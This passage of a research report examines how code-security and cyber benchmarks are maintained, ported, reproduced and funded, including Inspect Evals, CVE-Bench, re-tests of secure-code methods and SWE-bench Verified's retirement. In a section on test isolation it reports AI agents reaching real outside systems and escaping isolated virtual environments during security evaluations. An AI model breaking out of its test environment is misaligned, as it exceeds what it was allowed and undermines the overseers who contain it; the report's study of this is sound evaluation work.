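Inspect Evals updated its port of CyberSecEval 4 from version 2-B to 3-B on 21 April 2026. Some of the benchmark's tests use a second language model as a judge, which returns its marks in JSON, a structured format. Previously, the scorer couldn't read the marks if the judge added a sentence before them or wrapped them in formatting symbols, and according to the changelog they were "silently recorded as zero / False". The scorer now accepts both forms and logs a warning if it still can't read the judge's answer.

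The fix affected the phishing test, in which a model tries to trick a simulated victim. The published phishing scores come from version 1-A, ten days before the fix, so they could include false zeros. Each model's score is based on only three conversations, so a single false zero would affect it greatly. The insecure-code tests have no judge and were not affected, but their version number rose too because the whole suite shares one. A higher version number is therefore a reason to check the changelog, but it does not prove that a particular score would change.

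Labels also depend on people keeping the documentation up to date. The results section for this port still gives 2-B as the current version, although the changelog below it lists 3-B.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* offers two ways to compare a new model with an old one after a benchmark's version number has risen. Users can rerun the old model on the new version, or run the new model on the old version. Only the second works if the provider has withdrawn the old model. *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to find the old code in the project's history and install it. The current version labels date from 18 February 2026, and earlier versions in the history use an older numbering scheme.

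The task labels are especially useful because the collection changes so often. Its package went from version 0.22.0 on 25 September 2026 to 0.30.0 on 23 November, about one new version a week. A reader can see from the task labels whether CyberGym or Cybench changed in that time, which isn't clear from the package version alone.

### The register and the cost of review

Until May 2026, anyone could submit the code for a new benchmark, but getting it accepted took a lot of work. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required a quality review, a report on whether the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and an analysis of the logs for each model tested. A maintainer then reviewed the code. The checklist advised contributors to use AI agents for much of this rather than do it all by hand.

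On 8 May 2026 the Inspect Evals maintainers stopped accepting code for new benchmarks. *About the Register* explains that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package "was not sustainable". Two benchmarks in the same package may need incompatible versions of the same library. If the maintainers fix every library's version, the benchmarks conflict, but if they leave the versions open, an update can change the results.

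Authors now keep a new benchmark in their own repository and add it to a register in the collection's documentation. Each entry is a short file that points to one exact version of the author's code. Users install each registered benchmark separately, so an update to one can't break another.

Registration involves much less checking than the old process. Software confirms that the repository is public, that the specified code exists and that the entry isn't a duplicate. Anthropic's model Claude then checks that the code defines a runnable test, matches its description and does nothing malicious, such as stealing passwords. Benchmarks no longer have to follow Inspect Evals' rules on validity and scoring to be accepted, but Inspect Evals plans to show users how well each one does.

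The register therefore makes benchmarks easier to find and install, but their authors still have to maintain them. An entry points to the old code until someone updates it, so a benchmark whose authors have stopped working on it could stay on the register uncorrected for years.

The maintainers later restricted changes to the existing ports as well. By UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), only people they had approved in advance could submit code, although the contribution guide still welcomed bug fixes from the community. Everyone else can report a fault and supply logs, but can't directly submit a fix, even one they have already written.

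The maintainers don't give a reason for this restriction, but review time is a likely one. AI agents have made code much quicker to write, and the maintainers encourage people to use them in the contribution guide. But they also require a person to review and test the result, and ask contributors not to let an AI answer the reviewers' comments. A log that shows a fault probably takes less time to assess than a stranger's code. Security could be another reason, because many organisations install this package on their own systems.

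### Paying for three months of maintenance

In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 to cover staff costs from September to November on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations. AISI was paying £53,000 for those three months. Arcadia had asked AISI to fund three full-time posts instead of 1.5, but budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax cut the number to 1.2.

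Arcadia aimed to respond to bug reports within three days, usually with a fix. It estimated that meeting its response targets more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering work, apparently per week, but it expected to have fewer than 45. The collection then held more than 90 benchmarks, so 45 hours a week would have allowed less than half an hour for each.

With the donation, the budget would reach £90,000, enough for about three full-time posts. That is roughly £1,000 per benchmark for three months, which also had to pay for reviewing new ports and managing the project. The extra staff would maintain response times and work on problems that users had reported. Six people at AISI and two at its American counterpart, CAISI, had sent detailed feedback. Users complained of crashes, badly configured tools and scoring faults that nobody had noticed. Some evaluations had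 stopped working when a library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, moved to version 4.0.0.

The request raised the full $50,000. Neel Nanda, who gave the last $20,000, and Marius Hobbhahn, who gave $10,000, both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Some of the work had no funding. In *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, Duong reports 25 accepted changes to Inspect Evals over seven months, five of them unpaid, of work on Inspect projects.

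### Ports that differ from the original

A port can differ from the original even if it has no mistakes. The port of Cybench (Zhang and colleagues) has had 39 of the original 40 tasks since March 2026, when the maintainers removed MOTP over a licensing concern. The CyberSecEval 4 port leaves out the tests of autonomous attacks and of repairing vulnerabilities. The port's prototype for the repair test cannot build the software to confirm that a patch works.

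The CVE-Bench port is a copy of the original code from one point in time, and Inspect Evals' *CVEBench* notes that the original has since changed. Users of the port therefore need to check whether it includes the two grader corrections that Zhu and colleagues made in version 2.0. One of the port's two set-ups supports only some of the 40 tasks.

Scores can also differ because the port communicates with the model differently. 3CB is a set of small hacking puzzles, and its port doesn't use the original communication protocols. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* reports 82% for GPT-4o, compared with 73% in the original paper, and warns against comparing the two scores directly. The port has 11 tasks, so the gap is less than one task, which is too small to tell whether the port is easier.

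Even the name of a port may not identify the test. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of what Inspect can run, lists the programming benchmark Frontier-CS twice. The version in Inspect Evals has 238 problems, and the one in Inspect Harbor, another collection, has 172.

### Shared faults and few funders

Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection can become a single point of failure and spread its errors to everyone who relies on it. The scoring bug in the CyberGym port, for instance, affected everyone who had run it. CAISI based its own version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals, so it would have inherited any faults in the code it copied and would get later fixes only if someone transferred them.

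When many people share a port, one correction can also help them all, and someone is more likely to notice a fault. Some users already run their own quality checks because they don't fully trust the ports. Arcadia considers this duplicated effort, but independent checks are also one of the few ways to find an error that all users share. A standard way of testing ports would make these checks easier. For example, the Cybench port uses UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, a toolkit for security evaluations that can run the benchmark's solution scripts.

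Inspect Evals has had few funders. AISI paid for development and maintenance, the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported the volunteer groups, and donors on Manifund filled the gap in 2025. AISI is also a major user, so it has good reason to keep paying, but the 2025 budget cut shows that this doesn't guarantee enough staff. Outside users have little control over what the maintainers work on. *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, from the AI testing company Apollo Research, lists this lack of control as one drawback of relying on the underlying framework, though the company adopted it anyway.

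If the funding stopped, users could still install old versions and read the changelogs. But a task's version label goes up only when someone edits the task and recognises that the edit could affect scores. A change in an outside library can alter a benchmark's behaviour without anyone editing the task, and no paid staff would be looking for such changes.

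## How often benchmarks are maintained and results are checked

Someone later repaired or checked every benchmark in the previous sections, so those cases can't show how often this doesn't happen. Counts from related work give a better idea. They cover tools for testing machine-learning models, published experiments with language models in software engineering, and methods for making generated code safer.

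### Five active tools out of 28

In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 tools for testing robustness, or how well a machine-learning model copes with altered or hostile inputs. They counted a tool as active if the main branch of its GitHub repository had received at least one commit (a recorded change) in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active, 22 were inactive, and one, PromptBench, had been archived by its owner.

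The 180-day limit is fairly strict. Six of the inactive tools had received a commit earlier in 2025, so with a one-year limit, up to 11 of the 28 would count as active. But another 12 had not changed since 2023 or earlier. One of these was CleverHans, which has more than 6,400 stars on GitHub, the most of any tool in the study.

Much of the upkeep was keeping pace with other software. Owotogbe and colleagues searched the tools' issues and proposed changes for nine maintenance terms. Apart from changelog entries, the most common subject was the API, the interface through which programs call each other, with 320 matches. Another 104 concerned deprecation, the planned removal of an old function.

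### How long a tool stays active

The study also estimates how long such tools stay active. An ordinary average of their lifetimes would be misleading, because five tools were still active and nobody knows when they will stop. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts a tool only for as long as someone has been able to observe it. The estimated share of tools still active at age *t* is

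S(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

with one factor for each age up to *t* at which tools became inactive. In each factor, *n* is the number of tools still under observation at that age and *d* is the number that became inactive.

In an invented example with four tools, tool A becomes inactive after 12 months, tool C after 30 and tool D after 50, while tool B is 20 months old and still active. When A stops at 12 months, the estimated share of tools still active falls to 75%. B leaves the calculation at 20 months without counting as a failure. At 30 months, one of the two remaining tools stops, and the estimate falls to 75% × 1/2 = 37.5%. The median is the age at which the estimate first reaches 50% or less, which is 30 months here. Treating B as inactive at 20 months would have lowered the median to 20 months.

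For the 27 tools that were not archived, the median time from the first commit to inactivity was 40.63 months. The estimated chance of a tool still being active was 92% after one year and 30% after five. The paper also gives a second set of figures, with a median of 34.7 months and a 25.5% chance after five years. The medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, which is how long a tool must go without a commit to count as inactive, so the second set probably measures the time to the last commit. Both sets are rough, especially beyond five years, because few of the tools were still active and under observation at that age.

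### Why an inactive repository may still work

A tool without recent commits may be finished, or its developers may be working on another branch or in a separate copy. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore reserve the word "abandoned" for projects whose owners have archived them or announced that they have stopped. A lack of commits is even harder to interpret for a benchmark, because its creators may have frozen it on purpose to keep scores comparable.

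Recent commits don't show that a benchmark works properly. Judging by their commits, CWEval, CVE-Bench and the repository that holds CyberSecEval would all have counted as active in January 2026. Yet Santos de Moura and colleagues later had to fix three of CWEval's tests, CVE-Bench had a new fault in its WordPress tasks, and CyberSecEval still didn't check whether code worked. It would be more informative to rebuild a sample of benchmarks, run their reference solutions, and record how many reported faults the maintainers had answered.

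The 28 tools are also an imperfect stand-in for code-security benchmarks. Owotogbe and colleagues included only reusable software, leaving out datasets and packages that merely reproduce one paper, and their search favoured repositories with many stars. Many benchmarks start out much like the datasets and packages they excluded, so benchmarks may be maintained less often than these tools. But benchmarks may also need less maintenance. A robustness tool has to work with machine-learning libraries that change constantly, whereas the Copilot scenarios are short text files that can go unchanged for years.

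Many code-security benchmarks are also too young to compare with the 40-month median. CyberSecEval, released in December 2023, will not be 40 months old until spring 2027.

### New benchmarks alongside the old ones

Meanwhile, researchers keep producing new benchmarks. *TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 existing tests of secure coding before introducing its own. The table groups the existing tests by how they assess security.

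| Method of judging security | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Static analysis | 9 |
| Static analysis and a language model | 1 |
| Automated tests written for the benchmark | 2 |
| Fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs | 1 |
| A language model alone | 1 |
| Human reviewers | 1 |

The list omits some benchmarks, including SeCodePLT and BaxBench (which runs attacks against generated web applications). Three of the 15 listed benchmarks reuse tasks from earlier research datasets, but researchers published them under new names with new scoring rules, and the scores don't continue the old series.

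Damie and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks are hard to extend, because each new type of vulnerability or programming language requires new analyser rules, new tests or more expert work. In their alternative, the model chooses between two existing versions of a function, one from before a security fix and one from after, instead of writing its own. In one pair, from the networking software MiniUPnP, the fixed version checks that an address is not empty before copying data from it. The score is the share of pairs in which the model picks the fixed version, so random guessing would give 0.5. Fourteen models scored between 0.48 and 0.89.

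The program MegaVul can automatically extract such pairs from CVE records, which would remove much of the manual work of keeping a benchmark current. However, Damie and colleagues ran their experiments on a dataset that MegaVul's developers had already released, so they did not show that someone can add new vulnerabilities each year without further work.

TOSSS can't directly replace the older tests either, because recognising secure code is a different skill from writing it. Patir and colleagues measured a gap between models' knowledge of secure coding and the code they produce.

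### Repeating published experiments

A published score is easier to trust if another group can reproduce it. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat experiments from two leading software engineering conferences, ICSE 2024 and ASE 2024. They started with 78 relevant ICSE papers. Because so few had usable materials, they added seven ASE papers with an ACM badge, which conferences award for research materials. They then limited the test to papers that used OpenAI's models.

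| Stage | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Experiments with language models | 85 |
| Used OpenAI's models | 69 |
| Materials looked complete and runnable | 18 |
| Materials complete enough to run | 5 |
| Results partly reproduced | 2 |
| Results fully reproduced | 0 |

The team packaged each experiment in a container, supplied suitable versions of missing software, and had a colleague review every change. They ran each experiment several times and calculated a range that should contain 95% of the results. If the published figure lay outside this range, they considered a successful reproduction unlikely.

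Angermeir and colleagues could not re-run most of the 69 papers' studies, so they had no new results to compare with the published ones. Only 18 papers (26%) seemed to have usable materials, and 13 of those proved unsuitable on closer inspection, leaving five of the 69 (7%) that ran. That share might have been even lower without the seven ASE papers, which the team had chosen in the hope of finding better materials.

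The three experiments that ran but did not reproduce may have been correct when they were published. A commercial model can change while keeping the same name, and even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently. OpenAI promises that a dated version of a model stays the same, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has clearly shown whether it does. Even with complete materials, another group might therefore be unable to reproduce a published result or an old benchmark score for a commercial model.

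Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) did a larger but less detailed study, *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*. They reviewed 640 papers published between 2020 and 2025, along with the accompanying materials, for "reproducibility smells", signs that another group would struggle to repeat the work, such as a dead link to the code, a dataset without a version number, or a missing list of required software. They checked the code by inspecting each repository's files and instructions, whereas Angermeir and colleagues tried to run the experiments.

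Siddiq and colleagues found persistent gaps in available materials, descriptions of software environments and version records. They also found that a badge often shows only that materials exist, not that the code runs or will keep running.

The reported improvements in recent years are modest, and the choice of papers may account for some of them. The first 394 papers came from an earlier literature review that covered many journals, conferences and preprints. The other 246 all came from three leading conferences, which may have stricter rules on sharing materials.

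Both studies cover software engineering in general, so the rates for security benchmarks could differ. Security benchmarks may be available more often, since their authors want others to use them. But a benchmark that tests attacks needs old, vulnerable software, so its environment is harder to rebuild than one for an experiment on, say, writing code comments.

### Methods for safer code, tested again

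Many researchers use security benchmarks to show that a new method makes a model write safer code. If the benchmark has a fault, the method can appear to work when it doesn't. Two groups have since re-tested some of the best-known methods. The table describes four of these methods and the tests their developers originally used, as summarised by Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) in *Position*.

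| Method | What it changes | Original security test |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Adds a trained prefix that steers the model towards secure code | 60 scenarios, CodeQL |
| SafeCoder | Trains the model further on secure and insecure examples | 60 scenarios, CodeQL |
| CodeGuard+ | Changes how the model chooses each next token | 91 prompts, CodeQL and Sonar |
| PromSec | Rewrites the prompt until a scanner finds no weakness | Its own programs, Bandit and SpotBugs |

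CodeQL, Sonar, Bandit and SpotBugs are all static analysis tools. The tests use different tasks and scanners, so an 80% security rate for SVEN does not mean the same thing as an 80% rate for PromSec. SVEN and SafeCoder also used separate tasks, mainly HumanEval, to measure whether code works.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, tested all four methods for security and functionality on the same programs. They used 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, a general coding benchmark, and 1,201 from SeCodePLT. SeCodePLT had no functional tests they could use, so they created their own by having a language model write inputs for each task and running the reference solution to find the correct outputs.

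They first ran CodeQL on the datasets that the methods' developers had used and reproduced the published results, but the problem was what those results measured.

On the new tasks, CodeQL rated nearly all programs as secure, even those from models without any of the four methods, which left almost no room for improvement. Two other scanners, Bearer and Bandit, gave security rates about 25 percentage points lower for most models. For one model with SafeCoder, the rates were 98.8% with CodeQL, 65.4% with Bearer and 74.8% with Bandit. Dai and colleagues checked a sample of 44 programs by hand and found that each scanner missed vulnerabilities in at least 12 of them.

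The functional tests exposed a bigger problem, which is that a scanner can rate unfinished code as secure. In one task, the model had to create a set of files, write a random digit in each and return to the start of the file. The plain model wrote a working program with a path traversal weakness. With CodeGuard+, it wrote only the import lines and the name of the function.

For one model, Dai and colleagues read every program that had worked before a method was applied but afterwards looked secure and no longer worked. PromSec had removed code in 92% of these cases, SVEN in 75%, CodeGuard+ in 68% and SafeCoder in 60%.

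When GPT-3.5 used PromSec on the BigCodeBench tasks, the share of programs that passed every functional test and showed no weakness fell from 32.2% to 24.5%. One could object that this score is too strict, since a program that fails one small test may still be useful. Dai and colleagues therefore also calculated a more forgiving score, SAFE. Their 2025 preprint, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, gives the formula. For a single program it is

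SAFE = *s* × (e^*p* − 1) / (e − 1)

where *s* is 1 if the scanners find no weakness and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the share of functional tests that the program passes. A secure program that passes half its tests gets 0.38, and an empty function that passes none gets 0. PromSec lowered GPT-3.5's average on this score too, from 0.44 to 0.38.

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) re-tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python tasks with tests for both functionality and security. For SVEN and SafeCoder, they used the trained model files that the developers had released.

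| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Passed the functional and security tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Did not work | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

Tessa and colleagues also report a "consensus" rate, the share of programs that passed the tests, both scanners and a check by GPT-4o. The rate is 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. Adding requirements can't raise a pass rate, so at least one of the two sets of figures must contain an error. But both sets are far below the rates measured with CodeQL.

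The low rates alone don't show that the methods made the models worse. SVEN and SafeCoder ran on small, old models that often fail at programming anyway, and the comparison has no results for the same models without the methods. Dai and colleagues' comparison with unmodified models is better evidence that the methods themselves break code.

Tessa and colleagues also reworded the comments in the prompts. When they reversed advice such as "validate inputs", SVEN's security rate fell by 13 points and SafeCoder's by 8, measured with the type of test their developers had used. PromSec seemed to become more secure whatever they changed. With the reversed advice, 99.4% of PromSec's programs on CodeSecEval passed CodeQL, but 70.8% of the programs did not work.

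Such re-tests require developers to release their materials. Tessa and colleagues left out newer methods such as HexaCoder and SecCoder, either because the materials were not good enough for a reproduction or because the methods were close variants of the three they tested. Developers who release everything are therefore more likely to be publicly corrected than those who release nothing.

### The same number of attempts for everyone

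A method may produce working, secure code more often only because it uses more computation. Many methods call the model several times, for example to write a program, criticise it and rewrite it. Suppose a model's first answer is working and secure 30% of the time, and a method that uses four calls raises this to 50%. If the plain model used four calls to write four independent programs, at least one would be working and secure 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% of the time. A ranking program that picked a working, secure one often enough would beat the method with the same number of model calls.

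*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared 66 techniques with a best-of-*n* baseline, using the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. Some techniques aim to make code secure, and others aim to make it readable or fast. In the baseline, the plain model writes *n* programs, and a ranker that relies heavily on static analysis selects one.

| Result on the technique's main goal | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Better than best-of-*n*, beyond the 95% interval | 1 |
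| No clear difference | 43 |
| Worse than best-of-*n*, beyond the 95% interval | 22 |

One success in 66 is about what chance would produce, because a 95% interval would place one or two techniques above the baseline even if none of them differed from it.

Of the 66 techniques, 51 scored higher than a single answer from the plain model, so they may help a developer who would otherwise accept the first answer. But asking the same model for more answers and choosing among them would usually do at least as well. The security techniques reduced scanner warnings far more often than they increased the share of working, secure programs, which agrees with the two earlier re-tests.

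The main limit of this comparison is that it used one model for all 66 techniques. A technique designed for a weaker model may help a newer one less. In a smaller experiment, Kadam compared ten techniques with the baseline on four models and found a similar result. Only repeated correction with a static analyser and additional training beat best-of-*n*, and only on the number of problems the analysers themselves reported.

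Before these experiments, Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code. Only 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve. Few gave the baseline the same amount of computation or dealt with contamination. A language model helped select the studies and extract their results, and Kadam, the paper's only author, checked every decision.

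Only a modest part of the original claims is therefore reproducible. SVEN and the other methods reduce the vulnerabilities CodeQL reports on their developers' own tasks, and most techniques beat a single unassisted answer. The larger claim, that a method makes a model write more code that both works and is secure, mostly failed when other researchers tested both properties together or gave the plain model equal computation. The gains from newer models have held up better in the larger CWEval re-run and in Kadam's tests of 13 current models, where security rose with general ability.

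### A general coding test that got an audit

SWE-bench Verified is a general programming benchmark on which AI developers compete openly. Each task gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and requires it to change the code so that the project's tests pass. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark on 23 February 2026 because, in the company's words as quoted by Kadam, it "is increasingly contaminated".

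OpenAI had first audited part of the benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) and *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) describe the results. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks (27.6%), chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found signs that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training.

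Because OpenAI chose tasks that models tended to fail, its audit was well suited to finding undeserved failures. It would have missed most tasks where a faulty test lets a wrong answer pass. CVE-Bench's two main scoring errors both let wrong answers pass.

The benchmark remained in use after OpenAI stopped using it. Kadam gives the leading score on 1 September 2026 as 97%, or 15 failures in 500 tasks. The leading system therefore passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks, even if all 15 failures were among them. Some of the faulty tests may reject only certain correct solutions, but a system could also pass them because it had seen the expected answer. On 3 September, Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

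OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but that benchmark needed the repairs in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* within the same year.

The security tests in OpenAI's system cards received less attention. OpenAI was still using the uncorrected version 1.0 of CVE-Bench in the month it dropped SWE-bench Verified.

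## Why upkeep goes unrewarded, and proposals to change that

A repaired benchmark helps everyone who uses it, but whoever repairs it has to supply all the time and money. Researchers, model developers, funders and users could all do this work or pay for it, but each has reasons to leave it to someone else. Surveys and counts document some of these reasons, while others are plausible but untested.

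### Researchers get credit for new work

*From Papers to Progress* (2026), a study of software engineering research, reports that conferences, hiring committees and funders reward new techniques, and that replication studies face a higher bar for acceptance. One researcher complained that "too much effort goes into chasing 'new'". The study is good evidence of how researchers see their careers, but it doesn't show that they would maintain benchmarks if the rewards changed.

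Holmström and Milgrom argued in 1991 that rewarding work that is easy to measure draws effort away from work that is hard to measure. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies this economic argument to science. A hiring committee can count new benchmarks, but it can't easily count the wrong conclusions that repairing an existing one prevented.

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect in 31 benchmarks of language-model safety from 2022 to 2024. These test for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), prompt injection and hallucination, not code security. Two researchers independently tried to run each benchmark, with a limit of four hours. Of the 24 that came with code, 12 ran as published, nine ran after changes and three didn't run. The paper's headline figure of 39% is the 12 as a share of all 31 benchmarks, including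 the seven without code.

Citations showed no significant correlation with signs of upkeep, such as how often the authors changed the code or how quickly they answered questions. But with at most 27 repositories, only a fairly strong correlation would have been significant, so upkeep may still bring slightly more citations. The reputation of a benchmark's best-known author predicted citations much better. Papers whose code ran without changes also gathered citations faster than papers with no accessible code, so authors have some reason to release working code but less reason to maintain it.

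Chu and colleagues blame poor upkeep on short grants, shifting research interests, and peer review and citation counts that ignore code quality. They argue for these causes but don't measure them. They also found that benchmark repositories were updated more often than repositories for other safety papers, so benchmark authors don't seem unusually careless.

The known repairs to code-security benchmarks fit the idea that credit motivates upkeep. The corrections to CVE-Bench, the fixes to CWEval and the audit of CyberGym all helped produce papers. But repairs that nobody writes up are harder to find, which could explain part of this pattern.

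Benchmarks may also lose their maintainers when a student graduates or a grant ends. The evidence is mostly individual cases, such as the Stanford researchers who moved on from Cybench to BountyBench. A simple way to test how much departures matter would be to compare the date of each benchmark's last change with the date its first author changed jobs.

### Users make the same repairs separately

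Chu and colleagues needed about two hours on average to debug and run even the benchmarks that worked. Suppose 40 groups each spend two hours getting the same benchmark to work, while a proper repair, with documentation and review, would take one person ten hours. The repair would save 70 hours overall, but no group has a reason to spend ten hours to save itself two.

Separate repairs also make scores harder to compare. Six of the 27 repositories had problems with different versions of OpenAI's Python library. One of the two testers rewrote the calls to the library, and the other added code to make the old calls work. Both got the benchmarks running, but a reader of the scores would not have known that the software differed. The study didn't measure whether the scores differed too.

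Many of these users are early-career researchers, who have little influence over what conferences and funders reward.

### Developers choose which tests to report

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, argue that AI companies have little reason to drop a benchmark that makes their models look good. A new test also interrupts the series of scores that companies use in their publicity. The motive is plausible, although OpenAI publicly abandoned SWE-bench Verified.

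Vallez and colleagues claim more specifically that developers "almost never" report secure-coding benchmarks when they release a model. They give no count to support this, and Meta is an exception because it applied CyberSecEval to its Llama models. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic releases emphasise a different kind of test. The table lists security tests from company documents and news coverage.

| Model | Test | Reported result |
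|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, among others | Substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all cyber tests in the card |
| GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym: exploit a specified vulnerability in a remote target | 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | RemoteExploitBench: attack business software such as GitLab | 95% of tasks |
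| GPT-6 Cyber | Find vulnerabilities without the source code | 40.3% found |
| GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym Honeypot: leave a forbidden target alone | 99.93%, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Exploit recent vulnerabilities in Chrome and its V8 engine | Ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | External test by the security firm Irregular | Exploited unknown flaws, but solved none of the 15 hardest challenges |

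The Claude entry comes from Anthropic's own system card. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) and Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* report the GPT-6 Cyber results. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports the GPT-6.2 results.

Six of the seven rows measure attack ability, and the honeypot row measures whether the model stays within its instructions. None measures whether the code a model writes for an ordinary user is secure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a "Coding Deception" section, but it is in a chapter on honesty towards users.

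These examples are consistent with the claim by Vallez and colleagues but don't prove it, because summaries and news reports can leave out tests that are in the full system card. A proper check would count the tests in complete system cards from all major developers, including Google and the makers of open-weight models.

One likely reason for the emphasis on attacks is that the results affect release decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on tests that help determine whether a model has reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol both reached that level and that OpenAI tightened the restrictions on them. A poor score for secure coding doesn't trigger a comparable decision, so developers have less reason to run or fix such tests.

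Developers also decide how many results to publish. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes four cyber evaluations in detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model matches or exceeds two others "on all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". To judge that statement, a reader would need to know how many evaluations Anthropic ran but did not report.

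Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the old one, and chance decides which does better on each of ten tests. The new model will win at least four tests about 83% of the time. A developer that published only four wins could claim an improvement on every reported test. Nothing suggests that Anthropic does this, but publishing the total number of tests would rule it out.

Some tests in the table also show that companies re-run tests when it suits them. OpenAI gave the Chrome test to both GPT-6 Astra and its successor. The test used vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, which makes contamination less likely. But the test is internal, so its upkeep doesn't help other groups.

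### Attack tests are expensive to isolate

Most tests of generated code only need to run short programs in a container without internet access. An attack agent also needs a command line, hacking tools and a target, and it will look for ways to gain more access. Testers have to cut it off from real systems but still supply the software it would normally download. They also have to monitor the runs and be able to stop them.

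Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached real outside systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic temporarily halted its external cyber evaluations.

Isolation needs upkeep too, because an environment that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. Containers share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a kernel vulnerability can let an agent escape. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, and Business Today reports that 588 of these were previously unknown. Virtual machines offer stronger separation, but Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents also escaped from isolated virtual environments in controlled tests. Groups testing the strongest models may therefore need dedicated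 computers with no connection to other networks.

For a recent test, Britain's AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of 168 dollars in model fees. At that price, 12 attempts cost about 2,000 dollars. If two engineers built the network and each earned 10,000 dollars a month (both figures are assumptions), their work cost 100,000 dollars, about 50 times as much as the attempts.

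AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. The test still separates older models from the best ones, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but an institute that wants to track the best models will probably have to build a harder test. Building one leaves less money for repairing old tests.

Outside groups have run both CVE-Bench and CyberGym on open-weight models despite the cost. The burden is heavier with models that can attack the test environment.

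### Funders have no agreed responsibility

*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026), which proposes regional collections of benchmarks, says there is "no shared answer yet" to three questions: how often to re-run a benchmark, who maintains it and who pays for the computing. A funder can pay for a new benchmark with a single grant and point to a finished product, whereas upkeep has no end date. This open-ended commitment probably discourages funders, but there is little evidence beyond a few cases, such as the budget cut at Inspect Evals.

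The same proposal suggests that universities, public bodies and companies contribute benchmarks in return for recognition and access to everyone else's. This may well produce more benchmarks, but it would recognize contributors for adding new ones, so it could repeat the incentive problem it is meant to solve.

### Maintenance plans and replication tracks

Conferences could require a maintenance plan with every new benchmark. The plan would name the person who answers reports of faults, set a minimum period of support and state where the data will remain available. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend that authors also plan from the start how to withdraw the benchmark. Universities would have to contribute their researchers' time.

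One objection is that nobody can enforce such a plan after publication. Cybench, for example, never grew as planned. A handover rule would make the plan more useful because it would work even if the authors lost interest. It could, for example, let another group publish the next version under the same name if the authors didn't answer a serious fault report within 90 days.

A replication track would accept papers that carefully test an old result, whether or not they find anything surprising. Reviewers and conference organisers would do most of the extra work. The CWEval re-runs and the re-tests of methods for safer code show that replication can change conclusions, but those papers had striking results and were published without such a track. A separate track would matter more for re-runs that only confirm an old score.

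Researchers may avoid a replication track if hiring committees value its papers less than other publications. Conferences could publish replications in their main proceedings and link to them from the original papers, but universities would also have to count replications in promotion reviews.

### Artifact review

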